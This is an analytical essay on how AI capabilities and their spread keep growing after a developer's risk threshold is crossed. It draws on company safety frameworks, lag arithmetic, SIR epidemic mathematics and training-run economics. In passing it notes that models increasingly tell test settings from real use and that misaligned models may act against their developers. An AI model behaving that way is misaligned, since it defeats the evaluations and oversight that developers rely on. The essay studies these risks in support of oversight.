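# Momentum and overshoot after AI risk thresholds are crossed

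## Risk thresholds and what keeps moving after they are crossed

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or government sets in advance. The standard example is the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer or government also decides in advance what must happen once an AI model reaches the threshold, whether stronger safeguards, a delayed release or a halt to further work. Most large AI companies have published such thresholds, and both California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now call for them.

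Crossing a risk threshold does not stop anything by itself. People have to notice that a model has crossed it, decide what to do, and carry out the decision in data centres and products that are already running. In the meantime, models may keep improving, and more people may gain access to the ability that caused the concern. This further movement is overshoot, a term epidemiologists also use for the infections that continue after an epidemic has passed its turning point.

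### How a model is built and released

A present-day AI model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the data. Training then begins with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, which learns to predict them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular use yet.

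Post-training makes the base model usable. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or coding problems, and the training process rewards outputs that score well. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it work as an agent on long tasks with little supervision.

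A model can become more capable after its base model is finished. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release without repeating the pretraining. A model that tested below a threshold in spring can therefore be above it by autumn, even if its base model hasn't changed.

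Developers can release a model to different degrees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account, distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, a company's own staff use the model, and outsiders usually learn little about this period. In external deployment, the developer can keep the weights private on its own computers and sell access, so that it can later add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can run, copy and modify the open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall the copies.

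### Thresholds and triggers

Most company policies share a conditional form. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, says roughly that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay deployment or development if necessary. In the simplest example, X is the ability to guide a beginner through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is some assurance that ordinary users can't easily get that help from the model. This form is attractive because a company can commit to expensive precautions without slowing its work before the danger exists.

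A company that wants to know whether its new model can help a beginner build a biological weapon cannot test this by letting a beginner build one. It can instead ask the model exam questions about pathogens. If the model does badly, the company can conclude for now that it lacks the capability. A good result shows much less, because answering questions is far easier than coaching an amateur through real laboratory work. Karnofsky proposed a much harder test as a backstop, in which the model has to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task of equal difficulty. A model that passed might still add little danger in the real world, but no practical test would remain to check this. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on it.

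The threshold concerns what a model can do, while the trigger is the finding that sets off the response. That finding can be a test result or a judgement that the company can no longer rule the capability out. OpenAI announced a trigger of the second kind in August 2026, over the hacking ability of a forthcoming model, Astra. A trigger can come early if the company has built in a safety buffer (a margin below the dangerous level), or late or never if the tests miss an ability the model has. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which makes missed abilities a more serious worry.

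Companies differ considerably in what they promise to do after a threshold is crossed. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them had capability thresholds. Nine stated conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stated both. Naver, Amazon and xAI stated conditions for halting deployment but not development.

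The legal rules leave most of this to the developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Signatories of the European code must define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. This last requirement is useful because a company that has crossed one threshold must already have named another ahead of it.

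### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) most clearly shows the difference between a threshold that restricts release and one that also restricts development. It sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice real help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly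 dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI's High threshold restricts a model's release, and its Critical threshold restricts development as well. OpenAI may keep training a model that reaches High, but it commits to protecting the model's weights from theft during development and to having safeguards against misuse before external deployment. At Critical, it requires safeguards during training whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient at this level, so its instruction for all three areas was to halt further development until it had specified them.

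A company can therefore fully comply with a High threshold while its models' dangerous capabilities keep rising, because the rules at that threshold mainly govern who gets access. The division between the two labels is also not entirely clean. In cybersecurity, High also requires protection against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, when the company uses the model internally at large scale. In self-improvement, the only specific safeguard OpenAI lists at High is security.

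Critical is not a permanent ban either. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra broadly while describing it as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The halt is supposed to last until safeguards meet the standard, but OpenAI both sets that standard and judges whether its safeguards meet it.

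OpenAI rates each area separately, so one model can face several rules at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models OpenAI launched in November 2026 are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High in self-improvement. OpenAI has also begun to argue for conditions on training that apply even without a positive test. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

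### Detection, decision, execution

The lag is the time from when a threshold is crossed to an effective response. Its three parts can differ in length by several orders of magnitude.

Detection runs from the moment a model has the capability to the moment someone establishes it, or at least can no longer rule it out. Tests take time to build and run, and some thresholds include a delay in their definition. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement requires AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and to sustain this for several months. If "several" means three, about three generations of models will have passed before the condition is met. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research-scientist agent, which should appear sooner but is harder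 to identify.

Decision is the time people take to agree on what the finding means and what to do about it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

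Execution is the time from the decision until it takes effect. For a running computer job, this can be very short. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Detection and decision take longer even in an emergency, up to an hour under the targets in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise should pause the activity.

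Those timings apply to a model that is currently misbehaving, say by trying to break into a system. Responding to a threshold finding takes more than stopping a job. If the response requires a safeguard that nobody has built yet, execution lasts until it is built. In the same August 2026 statement, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs went ahead. A partial halt like this makes it hard to date the end of the lag.

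### What goes on moving

One kind of overshoot, capability overshoot, is the further rise in what AI models can do after a threshold is crossed and before an effective response. The other, spread overshoot, is the further rise in the number of people or organisations able to use a dangerous capability after someone has recognised it. A company that stops training but leaves its product on sale limits only capability overshoot, while one that withholds a model from the public but trains its successor limits only spread overshoot.

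Training is the most direct source of capability overshoot. When a test shows that a threshold has been crossed, a training run may still be under way and the next model may already be in preparation. The developer controls both and can stop them, at a cost.

Deployment mostly increases spread. Customers keep using a released model, new ones sign up, and other companies build products on it. Here too the developer keeps control as long as it alone holds the weights, though any restriction also affects the many users with harmless purposes. Deployment can also add some capability, because better tools let a model do more with the same weights.

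A company that halts development cannot make its rivals halt, and METR's comparison shows that some competitors never promised to halt at all. The relevant delay is the catch-up lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a rival or open-weight one. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten this lag. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems, and they note that the method works even when the stronger model's weights are private. Distillation alone cannot carry a model past the state of the art, so it mainly spreads existing capabilities.

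Copies of model weights are the hardest case. Once a developer has published the weights or a thief has taken them, no one can recall the copies, even if detection and decision go well. The developer can take down its own download page, but people who already have the file keep it and can pass it on.

### How far capability rises during a lag

The size of capability overshoot depends on the length of the lag and on the speed of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and the lag is *L* months, then by the end of the lag the measure has risen by a factor of

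2^(*L*/*d*).

With a doubling time of four months, a one-month lag gives a factor of 1.19 and a six-month lag gives a factor of 2.83. Bengio and colleagues cite an older estimate, based on evidence up to late 2025, that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

| Lag | Rise if capability doubles every 7 months | Rise if it doubles every 4 months |
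| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.68 times |
| 6 months | 1.81 times | 2.83 times |
| 12 months | 3.28 times | 8.00 times |

The overshoot depends only on the ratio of lag to doubling time. If progress becomes twice as fast, a company has to respond in half the time to keep the overshoot the same. Each part of the lag contributes a growth factor, and these factors multiply. If the doubling time is four months, three months of detection, one of decision and two of execution contribute factors of 1.68, 1.19 and 1.41, for a total of 2.83. Cutting execution to 35 seconds would still leave a factor of 2.00 from detection and decision.

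These figures are illustrative. The formula assumes that progress continues at full speed throughout the lag, which is wrong if the developer pauses part of its work early. It also describes a smooth trend across successive leading models, whereas any one company's models improve in steps. It does not describe how a published file spreads, because the number of people holding it follows a different curve.

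A measured score is also different from risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better in controlled tests than in real conditions, which makes test results a poor guide to practical usefulness or danger. An agent that can handle tasks 2.83 times as long is not 2.83 times as dangerous. The danger might jump if the added ability removes the last obstacle to an attack, or change little if the main obstacle is something else, such as getting the materials for a weapon.

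## Epidemics: why infections continue after the herd immunity threshold

Unlike the doubling formula, spread through a population has a ceiling, because eventually few people are left to reach. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with the SIR model, a simple version of equations that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. The model gives an exact definition of overshoot and a way to calculate its size.

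### The model and its threshold

The SIR model divides a population into three shares that always add up to 1. *S* is the share still susceptible to the disease, *I* the share currently infected, and *R* the share that has recovered and become immune. People move in one direction only, from *S* to *I* to *R*, at these rates:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

β measures how quickly infected people pass the disease on, and γ measures how quickly they recover. If an infection lasts ten days on average, γ is 0.1 per day. New infections are proportional to *S* times *I* because an infected person has to meet a susceptible one for the disease to spread, and everyone in the model is equally likely to meet everyone else.

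The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible. As the epidemic goes on, fewer of the people an infected person meets can still catch the disease, and the average falls to R0 × *S*, the effective reproduction number.

With R0 in place of β/γ, the second equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = γ*I*(R0 × *S* − 1).

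The number of infected people therefore grows as long as *S* is above 1/R0 and shrinks once *S* is below it. The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who are no longer susceptible at this turning point, 1 − 1/R0. It is 50% for a disease with an R0 of 2 and 80% for one with an R0 of 5.

### How many people catch the disease in total

The total follows from the first and third equations. Dividing one by the other gives d*S*/d*R* = −R0 × *S*, which means that the natural logarithm of *S* falls by R0 times any increase in *R*. Suppose the epidemic starts with a few cases in a wholly susceptible population, so that *S* is almost 1 and *R* is 0. At the end nobody is infected any more. If *z* is the share of the population that caught the disease at some point, then *R* has risen to *z* and *S* has fallen to 1 − *z*. This gives ln(1 − *z*) = −R0 × *z*, or

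*z* = 1 − e^(−R0 × *z*).

Epidemiologists call *z* the final size. Because *z* appears on both sides of the equation, it is usually found by starting with a guess and refining it. For an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.8 on the right gives 0.798 on the left, and repeating the calculation a few times with each new value gives 0.797. About 79.7% of the population catches the disease, although infections started to decline once 50% had caught it. The overshoot is the difference, about 29.7 percentage points.

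These extra infections happen because the epidemic is at its largest when it reaches the threshold. With an R0 of 2, 50% of the population is no longer susceptible at that point, with 34.7% recovered and 15.3% still infected. Each infected person now infects slightly fewer than one other on average, and those people infect fewer still. The chains of infection are dying out, but they start from 15.3% of the population and go on to infect almost twice that many others. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) points out that people who have escaped so far are at the greatest risk of infection at the peak.

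| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size | Overshoot (points) | Share of all infections that come after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 31.4% | 14.7 | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 79.7% | 29.7 | 37% |
| 2.5 | 60% | 89.3% | 29.3 | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 99.3% | 19.3 | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 10% |

### Why overshoot has a maximum

Overshoot is largest for moderately infectious diseases. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, proved that overshoot in the basic model cannot exceed 29.84% of the population, a maximum it reaches when R0 is about 2.151.

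The proof is short. Let *s* be the share of people who are still susceptible when the epidemic is over. At the peak the susceptible share is 1/R0, so the overshoot is 1/R0 − *s*. This expression contains two unknowns, but the final size equation connects them. In terms of *s* it becomes R0 = ln *s* / (*s* − 1). Substituting this for R0 leaves a formula with only one unknown:

overshoot = (*s* − 1)/ln *s* − *s*.

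Nguyen and colleagues find the maximum by differentiating the formula and setting the result to zero, which gives (ln *s*)² = ln *s* − 1 + 1/*s*. The solution is *s* = 0.1664, meaning that about five people in six catch the disease. Putting this into the formula gives an overshoot of 0.2984, and the final size equation then gives the R0 of 2.151.

Overshoot is small at a low R0 because the whole epidemic is small. It is also small at a very high R0, because the disease has infected most of the population before the peak and few people are left to infect afterwards. A small overshoot therefore does not mean that an epidemic is mild. With an R0 of 10, the overshoot is only 10 percentage points, but practically everyone catches the disease.

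### Manaus in 2020

Large epidemics that nobody tries to stop are rare, so there are few chances to test the model against real data. Nguyen and colleagues used the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a city of over two million people in the Brazilian Amazon. They estimated an R0 of about 2.3 from the early spread in March 2020, for which the model predicts an overshoot of about 29 percentage points. Using antibody data from the city's blood donors, they found that about 36% of the population had caught the virus when the effective reproduction number first fell to 1, in late April, and another 30% caught it between then and mid-August.

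The prediction matches the observed overshoot well, but not the share of people infected by the peak or by the end. With an R0 of 2.3, infections should have peaked after 56.5% of the population had caught the virus, and the total should have reached about 86%. The figures from Manaus are 36% and 66%. Both are about 20 points lower than predicted, so the differences cancel out in the overshoot, which is the second figure minus the first.

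The likely reason is that people in Manaus did change their behaviour. *Three-quarters attack rate of SARS-CoV-2 in the Brazilian Amazon* (Buss, Prete and colleagues, 2020), the source of the antibody data, reports that the city introduced restrictions in mid to late March and that physical distancing increased at the same time. Buss and colleagues think distancing and growing immunity together brought infections down. If so, the April peak came before the city reached its natural herd immunity threshold, and some of the later infections are not overshoot in the model's sense. The starting figure is also very uncertain, because many infected people never test positive for antibodies and others lose them within months. Depending on how they correct for this, the researchers' estimates of the share who had caught the virus by late April range from 5% to 46%. The 30-point estimate could easily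 be wrong by ten points or more.

I therefore treat Manaus as good evidence that a great many infections can follow the peak, but as weak evidence for the exact number.

### What makes overshoot smaller

Vaccination before an outbreak reduces the maximum overshoot in proportion to the share of people it makes immune. If 20% of people are already fully immune, Nguyen and colleagues' limit falls from 29.8% to 23.9% of the population. They also considered a population in which people get vaccinated faster when there are more infections. The overshoot is then multiplied by β/(β + λ), where β is the transmission rate and λ measures how strongly people respond to infections. If susceptible people get vaccinated as fast as they get infected, the overshoot halves.

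In an earlier version of the same paper, Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) simulated epidemics on networks of 1,000 people and found that the maximum overshoot was lower when the number of contacts varied more from person to person.

Changes in behaviour lower β for as long as they last. For an R0 of 2, cutting transmission by about 31% until the epidemic is over brings the final size down to 50%, the herd immunity threshold. There is then no overshoot, and people can return to normal life without starting a new wave. Overshoot can occur if the cut is either smaller or larger than this. *Lockdowns in SIR Models* (Moll, 2020) explains that a tight lockdown protects so many people from infection that the susceptible share of the population is still well above 1/R0 when the lockdown ends, so the disease can take off again.

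### Why stopping too early can bring a rebound

The same problem affects short interventions. With an R0 of 2 again, suppose a government could stop all transmission only once, until almost nobody was infected. If it did this when 5% of the population had caught the disease, the few remaining cases would start a second epidemic in a population that was still 95% susceptible. The total who caught the disease would reach 77.9%, compared with 79.7% if the government had done nothing. Stopping transmission at 25% would reduce the total to 68.7%. Stopping it at the peak, when 50% had caught the disease, would keep the total at 50%, because the remaining cases could no longer start a new wave. Each day the government waited after the peak would add infections it could have prevented.

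Di Lauro and colleagues found the same pattern with an imperfect intervention. In their main example, R0 was 2.5 and the intervention blocked four out of five transmissions for twice the length of a typical infection. The total number of infections was lowest when the intervention began after about 60% of people had caught the disease, close to the peak. They cite the 2009 influenza pandemic as a real case of acting too early. Many schools outside Mexico closed after their first case, and almost all the pupils were still susceptible when the schools reopened. The next introduction of the virus could then cause an outbreak nearly as large as the one the closure had delayed.

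But the best time to act depends on the aim. To keep hospitals from overflowing, a government should act earlier than it would to minimise total infections, so that the waves before and after the intervention are equally high. If it expects a vaccine or better treatment, it should act as early as possible, because people who fall ill later will fare better. Di Lauro and colleagues say that waiting for the peak makes sense only if no such improvement is likely.

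Moll adds that the rebound is partly a product of the mathematics. In the SIR model, *I* can become tiny but never reaches zero, so even a billionth of a case can restart the epidemic. In a real country, the last infected person can recover, and the disease is then gone if the borders are closed. New Zealand pursued this strategy in 2020.

### Epidemic models of AI

Researchers have applied epidemic models to AI, but mostly to questions other than overshoot. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, studied how AI spreads between firms, using website texts and the links among more than 380,000 companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Firms were more likely to adopt AI if they were located near producers of AI knowledge or closely linked to them. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats AI-written text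 as an infection that passes from models to training data and back to other models. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose an epidemic account of how unsafe behaviour spreads among AI agents.

None of these works deals with risk thresholds or with overshoot after a threshold is crossed. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) note in *Toward a new AI winter?* that formal models of AI's spread are still few. The comparison between epidemic overshoot and AI thresholds therefore has no tested model behind it, and each point of the comparison has to be judged separately.

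### Where AI resembles an epidemic

The analogy is strongest between active infections and the AI training runs and products already under way when a test comes back positive. Just as the 15.3% who are infected at the peak can infect others, these runs and products can lead to more of the same. A finished model can produce training data for the next one, and a customer's product brings in new users.

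In an epidemic without further intervention, the size of the overshoot depends on how many people are infected at the threshold. Something similar should hold for AI. A company with one large training run under way has less to stop than a company with five, even if both respond equally fast. A company can therefore limit overshoot before any test comes back positive, for example by waiting for the results on one model before training the next.

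Like the 2009 school closures, a month-long pause in training mostly delays the risk if the developer then resumes with the same safeguards. A pause is worth much more if someone uses the time to build a missing safeguard, just as an early lockdown is worth more when a vaccine is on the way.

Di Lauro and colleagues warn that new cases from elsewhere may also quickly undo the benefit of an early intervention in one place. A developer that withholds a dangerous model has the same problem if a rival releases a similar one.

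### Where the comparison fails

An epidemic slows down by itself because it uses up susceptible people, but AI capability doesn't depend on a fixed supply of anything. Shortages of chips, electricity or data can slow progress, but developers can buy or build more of them, and better models can help with the research. Even the number of potential users isn't fixed. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, each technology grows towards a ceiling, as an epidemic does, but progress in related technologies keeps raising the ceiling. So there is no reason to expect AI overshoot to end unless somebody decides to end it.

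The two kinds of threshold also mean nearly opposite things. Infections start to fall once the herd immunity threshold is reached, whereas a capability threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, and crossing it does not start a decline. In epidemic terms, it is closer to the first confirmed case of a new disease than to the peak. The further rise that follows includes all the growth before anyone responds, which epidemiologists would not count as overshoot.

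For this reason the 30% limit does not apply to AI. The limit also depends on recovery. People who catch influenza stop spreading it after about a week, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep and share it for years. Without recovery, γ is zero, R0 is infinite, and the herd immunity threshold rises to 100%. The epidemiologist's overshoot is then zero, although everyone ends up infected. Spread overshoot, however, can be very large. If 10% of the people who want a capability have it when someone recognises the danger, the other 90% may still get it.

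The SIR model also assumes that the virus never changes, and the epidemic in Manaus shows why this matters. By December 2020 about 75% of the city's population had caught the virus, according to *SARS-CoV-2 antibody dynamics in blood donors and COVID-19 epidemiology* (Prete, Buss and colleagues, 2022). This should have been enough to prevent another large wave, but the city had one anyway. Prete and colleagues attribute it to a new variant, Gamma, which probably spread more easily and could partly evade existing immunity. *Modelling of Waning of Immunity and Reinfection Induced Antibody Boosting of SARS-CoV-2* (Wei, Musa and colleagues, 2022) offers a rival explanation. Its model allows reinfection and can reproduce both waves with only 30% of people catching the virus in the first and 40% in the second. Under either explanation, the basic model, with its fixed virus and permanent immunity,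 was a poor guide to the second wave.

AI systems can change faster than viruses, and their users can change them on purpose. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that leaked systems can continue to become more capable. Capability and spread can then overshoot at the same time, as more people obtain a system that is still improving.

AI risks also differ from epidemics in how they spread. In the SIR model, new infections depend on how many people are already infected, so an epidemic starts slowly. A published model file can spread without person-to-person transmission, because thousands of people can download it from one website on the first day. Learning to use it may well spread from person to person, and Dahlke and colleagues' finding of tight clusters suggests that this can be slow. Ideas seem to spread differently again between AI agents. In *Coherence-Driven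 Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), beliefs spread further in clustered networks than in random ones, which suggests that agents often need to hear a claim from several others before they adopt it, whereas a single contact is enough for infection in the SIR model.

Epidemiology's advice to wait for the peak before acting would be dangerous to apply to AI. Waiting reduces total infections only because immunity builds up in the meantime. When a model crosses a capability threshold, no comparable protection builds up by itself, and there is no peak to wait for. A developer might reasonably take a few weeks to check whether a test result is right, but its models keep improving during that time unless it has already paused the work.

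## GPT-4 and its successors: what is already under way when a test comes back positive

Companies publish few of the dates that would show how much work they have under way when a test comes back positive. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an early case whose start and end dates are known.

### From the end of training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. "Training" here must mean pretraining, because *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a further six months in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make the model respond more safely. OpenAI had not yet published any capability thresholds, so the case is only a guide to how long testing and adjustment took.

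OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while it was testing GPT-4. ChatGPT at first used the older GPT-3.5, so millions of people were getting used to a model that scored in the bottom 10% on a simulated bar exam, when GPT-4 scored in the top 10%.

GPT-4 probably had most of its measured ability by August 2022, seven months before its release in March 2023. OpenAI found that the base model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version with RL, so a tester in August would have seen roughly the exam results that the public saw in March.

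Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, OpenAI also correctly predicted how many of a set of simple programming problems GPT-4 would solve. A developer with forecasts like these can prepare its response while the run is still going. But on one reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have given the wrong direction, and a forecast of a dangerous ability could fail in the same way.

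Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview provides the best dates for a 2026 model. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. In testing, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

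That is 42 days, compared with about seven months for GPT-4, but the GPT-4 figure counts from the end of pretraining, a date Anthropic did not publish for its model. If Anthropic finished pretraining in early September 2025, the comparable interval was as long as GPT-4's, and if it finished in mid-January 2026, the interval was less than three months. The endpoints differ too, since OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying members of the public. These dates therefore don't establish that the interval has shortened, but they do show that a model can be in wide use inside a company after one day of review, six weeks before any outside customer has it.

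### How long a training run lasts

The research group Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch expects this growth to stop once runs last around nine months, which the largest should reach in about 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

The limit comes from a simple trade-off. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms and train for less time. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, and that a run keeps the ones it started with. A run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date then achieves a total proportional to

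*L* × e^(−*gL*).

This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* first considered only hardware improvements, with *g* at 0.281, and got a best length of about three and a half years. Epoch later estimated that algorithms improve threefold and hardware 1.35-fold each year. At those rates, *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length falls to 8.6 months.

Developers don't necessarily choose run lengths this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* argues that two of the model's assumptions are false. But it also finds that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of Epoch's limits, and it predicts that a ceiling of roughly a year will hold as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent pace.

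A positive test in the middle of a run therefore leaves months of training at most. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a run would fall to 4.8 months. This could become relevant soon. Rijo reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it might imminently meet its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Shorter runs would not necessarily reduce overshoot, however, because developers could start new ones more often.

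The number of months left in a run is also only a rough guide to how much training remains, because Epoch believes developers can add newly acquired chips during a run. If a developer has used 60% of the planned computation after 5.4 months of a nine-month run, the remaining 40% would take another 3.6 months at the same rate, or 1.8 months with twice as many chips.

### Several generations at once

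Developers start work on a new model before the previous one reaches customers. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, it was already developing the next generation of models for general access, along with the safeguards they would need, and limiting who could use Mythos Preview did not stop that work.

Sales figures also suggest that new models quickly replace old ones. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Some of these may share a base model, so pretraining runs may be more than six months apart. But a company that replaces its products this often, and needs many months to train and test a large model, almost has to work on several at once.

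The average number of generations under way is the time each takes divided by the time between starts. Suppose a generation takes nine months of pretraining and three months of post-training and testing, and the developer starts a new one every four months. Three generations are then under way at once. When the first is ready for release, the second has one month of pretraining left and the third has been in pretraining for four months. If the final test on the first model comes back positive, the developer must also decide immediately what to do about the other two, and the second may already be more capable than the first.

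These durations are invented, because developers seldom publish how long each stage takes. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to date, since it can overlap with testing and continue after release.

### Finishing this run or starting the next

Suppose a developer tests a model after 60% of its planned training computation and finds that it has crossed a threshold. If the developer finishes the run, total computation rises by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. If it then trains a successor with ten times the computation of the finished model, the successor will have had 16.7 times as much computation as the first model had when it was tested.

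| Share of planned computation used at the test | Factor from finishing the run | Factor including a successor ten times as large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |

Finishing the current run would increase computation by a larger factor than training the successor only if the test comes back positive before the developer has used 10% of the planned computation. Such early results are probably uncommon. Anthropic ran almost all the evaluations it published for Mythos Preview on the final version of the model. Once a model is final, its run is over, and the remaining decision is whether to train the next one. Forbidding a larger run could therefore prevent most of the further growth in computation, even if the developer may finish its current one. Stopping only the current run would prevent very little.

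The comparison understates what a successor can gain, because algorithms improve between runs. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If the successor starts a year later and algorithms have improved threefold, ten times the raw computation amounts to 30 times the effective compute.

None of these factors is a factor of capability. OpenAI fitted GPT-4's loss with the formula

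*loss* = *aC*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is the computation, *b* is negative, and *c* is a part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. Taking −0.1 for *b* as an illustration, a 1.67-fold increase in computation lowers the removable part of the loss by 5%, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by another 21%. The successor still contributes more, but the differences are far smaller than 1.67 and 10 suggest. A slightly lower loss can also go with a large jump on a particular task, or with none.

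RL further weakens the link between computation and capability. If the developer uses an extra 5% of the original computation on RL, the model might become much better at finding software flaws if the training rewards exactly that. Post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam results, but it has since become a more important source of capability. A rule that counts only computation could therefore allow a short RL run that uses little computation but adds more danger than the last 40% of pretraining would have. OpenAI's RL pause of August 2026 addresses this concern better than a limit on pretraining alone would.

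### Stopping and resuming

A developer can stop a large training run without losing most of what it has already spent. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and Anthropic used several from different stages of Mythos Preview's training in its safety assessment. A checkpoint meant for resuming also has to include the state of the training program and its place in the data. With these saved, the developer can shut the run down and continue later from the same point. If it saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour of training by stopping.

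Suppose the whole run in the example costs $1 billion. The developer has spent $600 million by the time of the test and can't recover it, whether or not the run continues. The checkpoint preserves the training that money paid for. If the run was to last nine months, a one-month pause costs about $111 million if the chips stand idle, and less if the developer can use them for something else.

The developer still has a strong reason to continue, because another $400 million gets it a finished model that would cost $1 billion to train from the beginning. The $600 million already spent is not itself a reason. As a run nears completion, finishing it costs less, so the developer gives up more for each dollar it saves by stopping.

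The saved work also goes out of date during a long pause. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the paused run can't use the improvements, then after about ten months a developer could start again and reach the same result with the remaining 40% of the computation, so the checkpoint would no longer save any money. A two-week pause loses almost none of the checkpoint's value. This calculation leaves out commercial pressure, which may matter more, because a competitor can release a similar model within those ten months.

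Checkpoints also limit what a pause achieves. The model that tested positive is still on the developer's computers, where a thief could copy it, and the developer can resume training within hours of changing its mind. To prevent a quick restart, the developer would have to delete the checkpoints or give someone else a say in whether training resumes.

### Computing capacity ordered years ahead

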